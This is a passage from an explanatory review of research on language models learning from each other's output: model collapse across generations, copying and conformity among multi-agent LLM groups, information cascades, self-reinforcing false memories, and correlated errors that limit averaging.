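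Le repeated the test with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that wrote one character at a time. It misspelled most rare words in the first generation. After six generations of training on its own output, 4 percent of the rare words were left, compared with 41 percent when 30 percent of the text was fresh. In this test, much of the loss came from copying errors, in addition to the loss from random sampling.

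OPT-125m kept more rare words than drift predicted. Le returned to the setting of Shumailov and colleagues but had the models write without prompts, so that no human text could enter that way. After ten generations without fresh data, the lineage kept 59 percent of the rare words, compared with the 33 percent that drift predicted. Le suspected that the extra words came from the pretrained weights, which OPT-125m had after its original training on a large body of text. Each generation started again from those weights, so it had a supply of rare words that had never passed through the chain of copies.

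### A world of 2,000 changing facts

To study staleness, Le needed facts that become false. He first tried moving the source of fresh text from Darwin's book into Melville's and back. The lineages lacked some of the new vocabulary, but the new text contradicted nothing they had learned. Drift again explained the results to within 1 percentage point.

He therefore invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The human-written part of the training text stated where people lived, in 16 phrasings. The 200 best-known people appeared hundreds of times in a generation's training text, the next 800 a few times, and the other 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability u. OPT-125m could not have learned about these people beforehand, so all its information about them came from the lineage's training text.

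Le compared two ways of training a successor. In a restarted lineage, every generation begins with OPT-125m's original pretrained weights. In an inherited lineage, it continues from the weights of the generation before. After training, he gave the model phrases such as "X lives in" and recorded which of the 50 cities it considered most likely. With 30 percent fresh text, the average results for generations six to ten were:

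| Chance that a person moves (u) | Restarted: right | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: right | Inherited: outdated | Restarted on fresh text only: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 percent | 0 percent | 65 percent | 0 percent | 55 percent |
| 0.05 | 20 percent | 2 percent | 55 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent |
| 0.1 | 18 percent | 3 percent | 50 percent | 8 percent | 53 percent |
| 0.2 | 15 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent | 14 percent | 52 percent |
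| 0.4 | 12 percent | 8 percent | 28 percent | 21 percent | 53 percent |

The moves hardly affected the models that trained only on fresh text, because those models learned the current addresses in every generation. The lineages that copied became less accurate and gave more outdated answers as people moved more often. The same pattern appeared with 10 and 50 percent fresh text.

Some of the outdated answers are probably guesses that happen to match a former home, because the test always picks a city, even if the model has learned nothing about the person. At u = 0.4, a typical person has had about three earlier homes by the eighth generation, so a random guess matches one of them about 6 percent of the time. Subtracting such guesses leaves roughly 3 percent of answers truly outdated in the restarted lineage and 18 percent in the inherited one. Outdated answers are therefore a minor problem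 for the restarted models, which lose most addresses before they can go out of date, but a serious one for the inherited models.

Le also used these lineages to test his equation. He estimated φ and k from restarted lineages in the world where nobody moved, then predicted accuracy at each higher value of u without further fitting. For people who came up a few times, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and 6 at most. This is good evidence that loss and change combine roughly as the equation assumes.

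The equation failed in two other cases. The models barely forgot the 200 best-known people, so the static lineages contained too little information to separate φ from k. Some predictions were off by as much as 70 points. The equation also described the inherited lineages poorly. Inherited weights don't pass on facts with a fixed fidelity, and new training can overwrite an old address directly.

### Restarting or inheriting weights

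When nobody moved, inheriting weights was a clear advantage. A restarted model contained only information from its own training text, whereas an inherited model also kept what earlier generations had learned. With 30 percent fresh text, the inherited model even outperformed models trained only on fresh text, 65 percent to 55 percent.

Most of this advantage disappeared as people moved more often. At u = 0.4, the inherited lineage was only 16 points ahead of the restarted one and gave three outdated answers for every four right ones. Le compares inherited weights to an individual's memory, which is useful as long as the world stays the same. The inherited models still gave more right answers than the restarted ones at every rate of change he tried. Whether they were also more useful depends on how much harm an outdated answer does compared with an uninformed guess.

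Restarting works better when the pretrained weights already contain the relevant knowledge. Le trained further lineages on abstracts of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, again with 30 percent fresh text. He then measured how well the models predicted rare words in unseen abstracts, compared with models trained only on fresh abstracts. Restarted models assigned these words probabilities lower by a factor of about 1.6. For inherited models the factor was about 2.3 and still growing when the experiment ended.

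The results probably differ from those in the fact world because OPT-125m had already been trained on many of these words, but not on Le's 2,000 people. Restarting gives each generation the old vocabulary back, while an inherited model gradually loses it. The abstracts also show that loss affects the models as well as their text. Restarted models fell behind by more than twice as much on rare words as on common ones.

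Neither design closely resembles how companies build their strongest models. As of early 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model that had started from its predecessor's weights. A company that trains a new model from scratch also doesn't restore a fixed set of old weights. It usually trains the model on a much larger collection that includes old human text, which should reduce loss but may also bring back outdated facts.

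The experiments are also small. The largest model has 125 million weights, the fact world contains a single kind of fact, and each of its lineages ran only three times. The differences between lineages are large compared with the variation between runs, so the direction of the main results is fairly secure, but the percentages would surely differ for a larger model or for facts that depend on one another.

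Le's mixtures of fresh and copied text were also a harsh test, since at least half of each came from the previous model. By comparison, Bestvater and colleagues detected AI writing on only about a third of web pages published after ChatGPT's release, though pages written by people may also repeat a chatbot's answers.

### When copying changes the language

Neutral drift has no direction, because every word has the same chance of being copied each time it appears. A neural network, however, has biases that can push a lineage towards some forms and away from others. Researchers on cultural evolution study this as iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. In some mathematical versions, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' built-in expectations rather than the data it began with.

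In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for such effects in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about 7 billion weights each, more than 50 times as many as OPT-125m. The models produced 50,000 passages per generation for ten generations. Each generation restarted from the original weights, as in Le's restarted lineages, and trained only on the passages from the generation before. Guo and colleagues ran each version five times.

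Among 50 English sentence constructions, the rarest quarter had kept 32 percent of its original variety by the tenth generation, and the most common quarter had kept 88 percent. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted for almost nine.

The models also made English, German and Turkish more regular. In English, irregular verb forms declined by 43 percent over the ten generations. By the third generation, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", whereas the much more common "went" largely survived until the tenth. Drift alone would remove rare verbs at random, whether regular or irregular. The steady movement towards regular forms suggests that the models were also introducing a bias.

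One measure, how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, improved before it got worse. In LLaMA-2 it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in the first three generations, then fell to 0.31. The early rise also appeared when the lineage started from artificial text that was already highly regular, so cleaning up messy data can't fully explain it. A developer who tested only the first few generations on this measure might conclude that training on synthetic text was helping.

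Guo and colleagues prevented most of the later fall by keeping only the 70 percent of passages that another model rated best for comprehension tasks. Keeping a random 70 percent made no difference. Le likewise found that discarding a random half of the text had no effect, but that some filters favouring typical text made the loss of rare words much worse.

These results agree with Le's that rare material disappears first. They are weaker evidence of how quickly it disappears, because Guo and colleagues generated text with settings that favour likely words and exclude the least likely ones. These settings caused some of the loss, a problem Le avoided by sampling without a cut-off. Guo and colleagues also measured the structure of language, not whether statements were true. A model could write "wringed" instead of "wrung" and still correctly state who had wrung what, or write a grammatical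 sentence that gives a person's previous address as their current one.

### Errors without a liar

Distorted copies occurred in Le's fact world, but only by accident. A model that has forgotten where someone lives still writes sentences that place the person in some city, and the next model trains on those sentences. Le's equation counts these errors as losses, along with facts that drop out of the text.

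Accidental errors tend to be scattered. If a model guesses blindly among the 49 wrong cities, none of them gets much support, and a few true sentences may outweigh them all. Outdated answers are more persistent because all the old sentences about a person name the same city. A deceptive demonstrator could have the same effect on the next model by repeating one city where the person never lived.

The demonstrators in the experiments of Le and of Guo and colleagues passed on samples of what they had learned, and none deliberately falsified particular facts. The experiments therefore support the idea that copying loses rare knowledge and, in Le's case, that it preserves outdated knowledge, but they don't test how much deliberate distortion a lineage can withstand. A share of fresh data that is enough to correct scattered mistakes might be far too small to correct a falsehood that a source repeats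 in every generation.

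## What do AI agents do when they can copy one another?

In the experiments on model collapse, researchers decided what each model copied, but an agent doing a task often decides for itself whether to explore, look at what another agent has found, or act on what it already knows. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) gave language models this choice in a game adapted from the tournament that copiers won.

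### Ten agents and 25 arms

The game is a bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Each of its 25 arms has a fixed average payoff unknown to the players, and each pull gives a random amount around that average. Players who stick with the best arm they have found may miss a better one, but trying other arms means giving up some payoff in the meantime.

Ten agents played the same bandit for 100 rounds, each for its own winnings. In every round, an agent could look up which arm another agent had just pulled and how much that agent had won, before pulling an arm itself. Unlike in the tournament, an agent could look and still earn something that round, but looking used up tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for deciding whom to watch and which arm to pull. It couldn't save tokens for later, and if it ran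 out before pulling an arm, it earned nothing that round.

Jha and colleagues first confirmed that watching others could increase an agent's earnings. They used upper confidence bound (UCB), a simple algorithm without a language model. UCB takes the average payoff it has seen from each arm, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. A second version used the same rule to decide whom to watch, if anyone. Agents using this version each earned 25.68 more over the game than agents that could not watch, or about 0.26 per round, mainly because they found good arms sooner. The advantage weakened only when payoffs changed as often as every ten rounds.

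The language models did not get this benefit. The table compares agents that could watch others with agents of the same model that could not:

| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5 percent | −30 percent |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0 percent | −42 percent |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7 percent | −52 percent |

Only GPT-OSS's per-token loss was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. When they compared groups that had used equal numbers of tokens, none of the three models showed a clear gain or loss. The most cautious interpretation is that watching others used tokens without reliably helping the models, even though a simple rule benefited from it in the same game.

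### Better arms, but fewer of them

In 93.2 percent of the pulls that allow a comparison, the arm a GPT-OSS agent copied had a higher average payoff than the best arm that agent had found alone. But agents that saw a peer doing well moved to the same arm and stopped trying others, so the group explored far fewer arms than ten solitary players did. As in Rogers' model, copying helped the copier but left the group with fewer explorers.

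Qwen's agents also often ran out of tokens while reasoning about whom to watch, so they pulled an arm in only 81 percent of rounds, compared with 98 percent when they played alone. Their total reward still rose slightly, so they must have earned about a fifth more per completed pull. The lost rounds therefore seem to have hidden a real benefit from watching others.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, applying the same changes to solitary players for comparison. To stop agents from running out of tokens, they reserved half for the pull. Qwen's agents then completed about 20 percentage points more of their pulls, but gained only a little over the solitary players. To make agents explore, the researchers barred them from watching in a random 15 percent of turns and made them pull an arm they had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS agents then tried more arms, but watching others still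 gave no model a reliable advantage. The researchers conclude that agents must also be able to weigh what they see against what they have found themselves.

A search game with a larger model supports this. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), sixteen copies of GPT-OSS-120B looked for the highest payoff on a 101-by-101 grid. Over 15 rounds, each agent saw everything that three neighbours had tried. The agents chose a point next to a neighbour's last choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people in an earlier version of the game.

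Two statistical search algorithms copied almost as often as the language model, but they found a point within 1 percent of the maximum in 91 to 99 percent of games, compared with 25 to 54 percent for the language model. Frequent copying therefore does not explain the language model's worse results. Among the algorithms' agents, those that copied more also earned more, with a correlation of almost 0.9. For the language model the correlation was 0.25, which suggests that its decisions to copy depended little on whether a neighbour's point was worth copying.

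The agents also started at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so sixteen agents learned no more in the first round than one could have. Adding one sentence that told them to start at a random point raised the average payoff by 9.44 points out of 100. Changing who could see whom never made a difference of more than 3 points.

Language models can be just as hasty in choosing a demonstrator. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could hand tasks to either of two peers over 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one, and never went back to compare.

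### Copying skill files

Jha and colleagues ran a second experiment with written skill files because an agent can improve a method it copies, whereas a bandit arm is the same for everyone who pulls it. Groups of five agents worked on questions whose answers had to satisfy several constraints. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill file, test one on 100 practice questions, copy the file another agent was using, or leave its collection unchanged.

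At equal cost, copying gave neither model a clear advantage over agents working alone. The difference was 0.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 for GLM-5.3-Flash, both small enough to be due to chance. But copying changed how the agents learned. GPT-OSS agents copied in 36 percent of rounds and used a third fewer tokens, partly because they had to test every revised file on the 100 practice questions, while a copied file came with its score. GLM agents copied in only 8 percent of rounds, mostly early, and improved sooner, though solitary agents had nearly caught up by the end.

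This made early copying look useful, so the researchers tested it directly by giving every agent exactly four chances to copy. GLM agents that had to use all four in the first ten rounds finished 2.4 points below agents that spread them over the whole run. About a fifth of the files copied early on were still the file that every agent had started with, and agents that waited found more worth copying.

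Copying also reduced variety. At the end of a typical GPT-OSS run, all five agents used files descended from a single early revision, whereas five solitary agents had almost five separate lines of descent. In GLM groups, about two lines survived. This did not lower accuracy within 49 rounds, but the type of task never changed, so the groups never needed the alternatives they had dropped.

Much simpler decision-makers did surprisingly well. When the choice between revising a file and copying a peer's was random, the agents used about three-quarters fewer tokens than a standard program for improving skill files alone, and their final accuracy was within about a point of the program's. Cleverer ways of choosing which peer to copy made no clear difference, perhaps because copying had left the peers with nearly identical files.

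### A message board that nobody had to use

Two months later, a different experiment found large gains for some models. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five instances of one model eight hidden mathematical functions each. Each function turned six input numbers into one output, but only three of the inputs affected the output. For each function, an agent could choose inputs and see the exact output a few times, and then had to write a program that predicted the output for new inputs. Perfect predictions scored 1, and always answering zero scored about 0.5.

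Each agent worked in private and received a score only for its own predictions. In one version, the instructions mentioned that a shared message board was available, but not that other agents existed or that anyone should use it. The table shows six of the thirteen models, with eight queries per function and all five agents working on the same functions:

| Model | Score without the board | Score with the board | Messages per run |
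|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 0.943 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 0.765 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 0.783 | 35.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 0.583 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0 |

Only the first three models gained substantially. Argon's gain was very large. On a single function, a rise from 0.629 to 0.943 would mean that the average squared error had fallen by about nine-tenths.

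What the agents posted explains much of the difference. Most Fable agents looked at an empty board, solved the problem alone, and posted a summary when they had finished. With eight queries, only 4 percent of Fable agents read a message from a peer, and with 16 or more, none did. Sol and Astra agents pooled their raw observations instead. Five agents with eight queries each can pool 40 observations of the same function, which is more than a solitary agent gets with 32 queries.

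Argon agents also coordinated before using up their queries. In one run, an agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and the agents then queried different points. In a comparable Astra run, the agents first shared results after seven of their eight queries, too late to divide up the work. This is a plausible reason for Argon's larger gain, but the evidence is limited to a few transcripts that the researchers read closely and labels that a language model assigned to the messages.

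Fable and GPT-5.6 Terra posted more when they had fewer queries, as the costly information hypothesis predicts. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries and less with 4 or 32. With 4, they tended to ask for general advice and often failed to notice that they were working on the same functions. With 32, some decided they had enough data of their own, and the gains from the board largely disappeared.

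Agents also posted more when they had more functions in common, although the effect was statistically clear only for Sol and Astra. Sol agents with 16 queries posted about 3.5 messages per run before reading anything from a peer, whether or not they shared functions. After reading a message, they posted about 8 more if they shared no functions and about 32 more if they shared all of them. They seem to have tried the board first, then used it more when the replies were relevant.

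No agent on the board had a reason to lie, and the observations contained no errors. In another version, the researchers replaced the board with a note in a shared folder from an unknown agent asking for data. Sol and Astra agents answered the note in every run that had four or eight queries. Some Fable agents reasoned that it might not be trustworthy. The experiment cannot show which reaction would do better if some agents posted false data.

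### Information cascades

Agents that see only each other's conclusions can all reach the same wrong one, even if each reasons well. Suppose a program has started to crash, and the cause is either a pandas upgrade or a damaged data file. Several agents judge the cause in turn. Each has a private clue that points to the true cause two times out of three, and each hears the earlier judgments but not the clues behind them.

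The file is to blame, but the first two agents happen to get misleading clues and blame pandas. The third agent's clue points to the file. From the first two answers, it infers two clues for pandas against its own one for the file, which makes pandas twice as likely, so it blames pandas too. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third, which would have given the same answer with either clue. The fourth therefore faces the same choice as the third, and so does every later agent.

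Economists call this an information cascade. In the example, the first two agents are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two agents start over. One group in five therefore gets stuck on the wrong cause, however many agents it has. If 101 agents voted before hearing one another, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

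*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used this kind of problem to measure how nine language models weigh a private clue against the verdicts of one to three advisers. An ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. When clues and advisers were right only 55 percent of the time, the models gave a weight of more than 1.5 to the advisers and 0.8 to their own clue. An agent with those weights would follow a single earlier verdict against its own clue, so a cascade would begin with the first agent. The cascade would be wrong 45 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for ideal reasoners. When the clues were more reliable, the models gave too little weight to both sources.

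The advisers in that study were fixed, so no cascade could develop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made cascades possible by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unknown songs. The language models were given titles and lyrics for 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of those songs to recommend.

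For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without knowing what others had done, and their choices measured the model's preference for each song. Another sixteen groups of 720 agents chose one after another and saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

Early choices had a lasting effect. The choices of the first 30 agents in a group predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, in 12 of 13 models when the list was in random order and in all 13 when popular songs came first. Different groups of the same model therefore ended up with different hits. When only the counts were shown, the models departed from their independent preferences about nine times as much, on average, as people had in Music Lab. When the list was in order of popularity, they departed about four times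 as much as people had.

People also corrected themselves more reliably than the language models did. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched independent preferences better than earlier ones. For the models, the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The comparison is rough because people listened to and downloaded the songs, while the models read lyrics. There was also no right choice of song, so the experiment measures how strongly agents follow each other, not how often they are wrong.

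### When does a wrong majority win?

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, used multiple-choice questions with right answers. Agents answered alone, saw how many peers had chosen each option, and could then change their answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71 to 100 percent of the time, while groups that started mostly wrong did so at most 32 percent of the time. The turning point was about 36 to 39 percent right answers.

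Increasing the group from six to 24 agents made no difference, and groups that mixed models did worse than their best member. This fits with *Physics of Agents* (2026), in which communities of agents tended to move towards the correct answer as they exchanged messages. If enough agents start with the right answer, following the others usually helps.

Hu argues that it is hard to block only the harmful changes of mind. A change is harmful only if the agent's first answer was right, and the agent was unsure of that. The best signals available from the models, including their internal activity, separated right from wrong first answers with a score of 0.64 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hu calculates that a filter would need a score of about 0.96 to prevent a group from collapsing into a wrong consensus.

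Instructions have the same limit. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that telling a model to trust itself more made it reject peers who were right as well as peers who were wrong. Across the 23 models studied, when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, models gave up a correct one on 23 percent of multiple-choice questions and on 71 percent of questions where they had to recall the answer without options.

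Whether agents talk before or after they vote also affects the result. In *POIROT* (2026), teams of agents had to identify which member had caused a failure. When they read each other's self-assessments before voting, unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and task, and accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two models on a trading task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 2,677 logs in which a group had reached its decision in a flawed way. In 1,913 of them, the agents had agreed too early, without verifying the answer independently.

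### Does the shape of the network matter?

The agents in these experiments mostly saw the whole group. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied who could see whom. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In a star, six agents reported to a central one, which decided at once. In a ring, each agent exchanged verdicts, confidence levels and short reasons with its neighbours for up to ten rounds. A formula then combined an agent's own verdict with theirs. The results for GPT-4o, which was right 70 percent of the time alone, were:

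| Network | Accuracy | Rounds until all agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 82 percent | decided in one round |
| Ring with two neighbours each | 79 percent | 5.1 |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 85 percent | 3.4 |

These figures come from the setting that usually worked best, in which the formula gave an agent's own verdict a weight of 0.75. With a weight of zero, the fully connected group was right only 74 percent of the time. Differences of a few points between networks may be due to chance, since the researchers say only that the standard errors were below 9 points.

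The accuracy of a star network depends on its central agent. With GPT-4o at the centre and a mixture of GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 around it, accuracy was 82 percent. With GPT-3.5 at the centre of a similar mixture, it was 77 percent. The central agent also agreed more often with agents that ran on the same model.

Fully connected groups were fast and accurate on average, but they produced more confident errors. One group considered the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four of the seven agents correctly rejected it at first, and they were slightly more confident than the other three. Three rounds later, all seven accepted it, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80.

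Applied to the first verdicts, the formula alone would have left the four correct agents' verdicts unchanged, whatever weight it gave to their neighbours. The agents must have changed their own verdicts after reading an appealing but poorly supported argument that spiders run to the nearest cover, which may happen to be a person. A correct majority is therefore less safe when agents share arguments than Hu's experiment with bare counts suggests.

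### Why do some groups gain and others not?

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from whether exploring lowers an agent's own payoff. In the bandit, an agent that tries an unfamiliar arm gives up the payoff of a good one, so each agent does better if another explores instead. In the message-board experiment, an agent could not save its queries or exchange them for anything, so even one that relied on its peers' data had no reason to stop collecting its own. Rogers' paradox arises because copying replaces exploration, which could hardly happen in this experiment. If queries had lowered an agent's score, some Argon agents might have left them to others.

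The two studies also held different quantities equal in their comparisons. Jha and colleagues counted every token that every agent used and compared groups of agents at equal total token use. Eichhorn and colleagues compared scores at an equal number of queries, so their results do not show how much extra computing the conversations took.

What the agents share also matters. An agent can only accept or reject a vote count or a finished answer, but it can use an observation to build its own answer or test another agent's. An Astra agent that received a formula from a peer could test it on data it already had. The bandit players also saw real observations, but their peers kept pulling the same few good arms, so they learned little from each new observation.

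Stronger models generally resist a wrong majority better. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with up to 4 billion weights gave in to seven unanimous wrong peers 28 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for models with 27 billion or more. A single ally made the large models give in less often, while the smaller ones held out only once the wrong side had lost or nearly lost its majority. Hashemi and colleagues likewise found that models with higher scores on a general ability test conformed less.

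*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), by contrast, reports that when large models judged the same case in turn, they agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors. Small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors. The later large models therefore added almost nothing, but this doesn't prove that they copied, because they might have given the same verdict separately.

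Performing well alone is also not enough for a model to benefit from copying. Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about as well as Argon alone, but gained almost nothing from the board. Argon's agents stood out because they organised who would explore what.

### When an agent copies its own notes

An agent can also reuse its own earlier conclusions without checking them. Many agents save notes and reload them for later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents follow saved examples closely, including any mistakes in them. If the agent saves the new result, the mistake can spread to further tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this reuse from a worse case, in which the agent turns the effects of an old mistake into a new general lesson. Deleting the original note would then not remove the error.

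In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed such a memory over 150 steps. The memory started with ten notes about an invented company, nine of them containing the same false figure. At each step, the agent read eight notes chosen at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the memory. The agent never deleted anything.

Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with a mostly false memory, 39 with a mostly correct one, and only eight with a mixture. The more false notes an agent read, the more likely it was to write another, so an early shift in either direction tended to reinforce itself. Larger frontier models did no better, with 85 percent of their runs ending up mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

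Prior knowledge gives models some protection against false notes. In a version with real facts, such as the capitals of countries, models that read only false notes repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time when their prior knowledge of the fact was weakest and 41 percent when it was strongest.

True notes helped most when they came early. Chen and colleagues made a fixed number of the new notes true, whatever the agent had answered. Without this, 47 percent of runs in a small first test ended with mostly false notes. The share fell to 40 percent when the true notes came at the end, 33 percent when they were spread out, and 20 percent when they came at the start. A larger test showed the same order. A false note does more damage the longer an agent keeps reading it. The skill-file agents, by contrast, had done better by waiting to copy, because their peers needed time to find something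 useful.

The researchers also tried a safeguard that saved a new answer only if it agreed with most of the existing notes. When most of the memory was already false, this rule blocked corrections, and the share of false notes rose to 99 percent for every model.

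## Does learning from very many copies cancel their errors?

Copiers in the biological models adopt the answer of one demonstrator or a few, so their success depends on whom they pick. Similarly, an agent that reads eight notes from its memory can be unlucky in which eight it gets. This kind of luck should hardly matter for a language model in training, which reads millions of texts. Gradient descent changes the model's weights a little after each batch of text, so the finished model reflects the whole collection. If the mistakes in individual texts cancelled out, a model could learn the truth from demonstrators who are often wrong.

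### What an average removes

The simplest case is a learner that averages n estimates of the same number. Suppose each source's error is zero on average and has variance s², and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so the result is

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

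The first term shrinks as the number of sources grows. The second, rs², stays the same however many there are.

As an invented example, suppose web pages report the attendance at a concert and are typically off by 1,000 people. The typical error of their average is then:

| Number of pages | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 316 | 608 |
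| 100 | 100 | 554 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 548 |

The errors might be correlated because many pages relied on the same early news report. Reading more pages averages out their typing errors and rounding, but leaves the reporter's mistake in place. If r is the correlation between any two sources' errors, the average of n sources is as accurate as the average of n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. That number never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.3, a million pages are only as accurate as about 3.3 independent ones. The formula also assumes that overestimates and underestimates balance. If organisers usually exaggerate attendance, averaging doesn't remove the exaggeration either.

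Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested the averaging argument with 15 fairly small models and 529 questions that require a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the errors in two answers correlated at 0.91 when both came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be equivalent to about 1.7.

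Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single agent. The copies answered separately, so they had not influenced one another, but they all started with the same misconceptions. If their answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let the agents debate for three rounds, the answers moved much closer together, but the shared error hardly changed.

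### Matching the data or giving the most common answer

Many answers cannot be averaged. If some texts claim that fillna() accepts an argument and others that it doesn't, there is nothing halfway between them. A language model learns a probability for each claim instead. Let p be the share of texts that make the true claim, and q the probability the model gives it. Training pushes the model to minimise its average loss,

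−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. A model that fits its data perfectly, and picks its answers at random according to these probabilities, therefore repeats a false claim exactly as often as the data do. Le calls this probability matching. If 30 percent of the texts are wrong, the model is wrong 30 percent of the time, whether it has read a thousand texts or a billion. It is no more accurate than an agent that copies one text at random.

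A developer can also make a model always give its most probable answer. If there are only two possible answers, such a model is always right when true statements outnumber false ones and always wrong otherwise. A drop from 55 to 45 percent true statements would therefore change all its answers from right to wrong.

With more possible answers, as in Le's world of 50 cities, the model can give the right answer even when far fewer than half of the texts state it. If 10 percent of the sentences about a person name the right city and the other 90 percent are spread evenly over the 49 wrong ones, each wrong city gets less than 2 percent. But if 11 percent of the sentences name the same wrong city, the model will always give that city.

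Outdated answers have this kind of concentrated support, which is why the majority-answer model in Le's version of Rogers' model needed 32 percent fresh data instead of 12. The size of the difference depends on his simulation's setup, in which each generation's training text contains nine statements about each fact. After a fact changes, only fresh statements give the new answer, so the next model switches only if at least five of the nine are fresh. For an outdated fact, this happens about once in 500 generations when 12 percent of the text is fresh, and about once in eight when 32 percent is. A model that matches its data replaces outdated answers at that faster rate with only 12 percent fresh text.

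A larger corpus makes this worse. With 99 statements per fact instead of nine, the required share of fresh statements is about 44 percent by the same calculation, and it approaches one half as the number of statements grows. Fresh statements sometimes form a majority of a small sample by luck, but almost never of a large one, so the averaging that removes random mistakes also removes early reports of a change.

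### How often do models make the same mistake?

How much averaging can reduce error depends on r, which is hard to measure for web pages. Several groups have measured a similar quantity for language models, whose output is a growing part of the web.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

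Models should share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes this partly to attractive wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, less than the 90.5 percent of the best single model. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

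Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effect of hard questions from that of shared mistakes. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main set of questions, the panel was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Question difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7 percent of this gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven.

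Forecasting gives a higher correlation still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical correlations for human forecasters. The last column of the table applies the limit of 1/r:

| Sources | Average correlation of errors | Most independent sources they can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.3 to 10 |
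| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Different models making rough estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three models forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The rows suggest that adding more models like the current ones soon stops helping. They don't show that forecasting models are more alike than judging models, because the rows come from different tasks.

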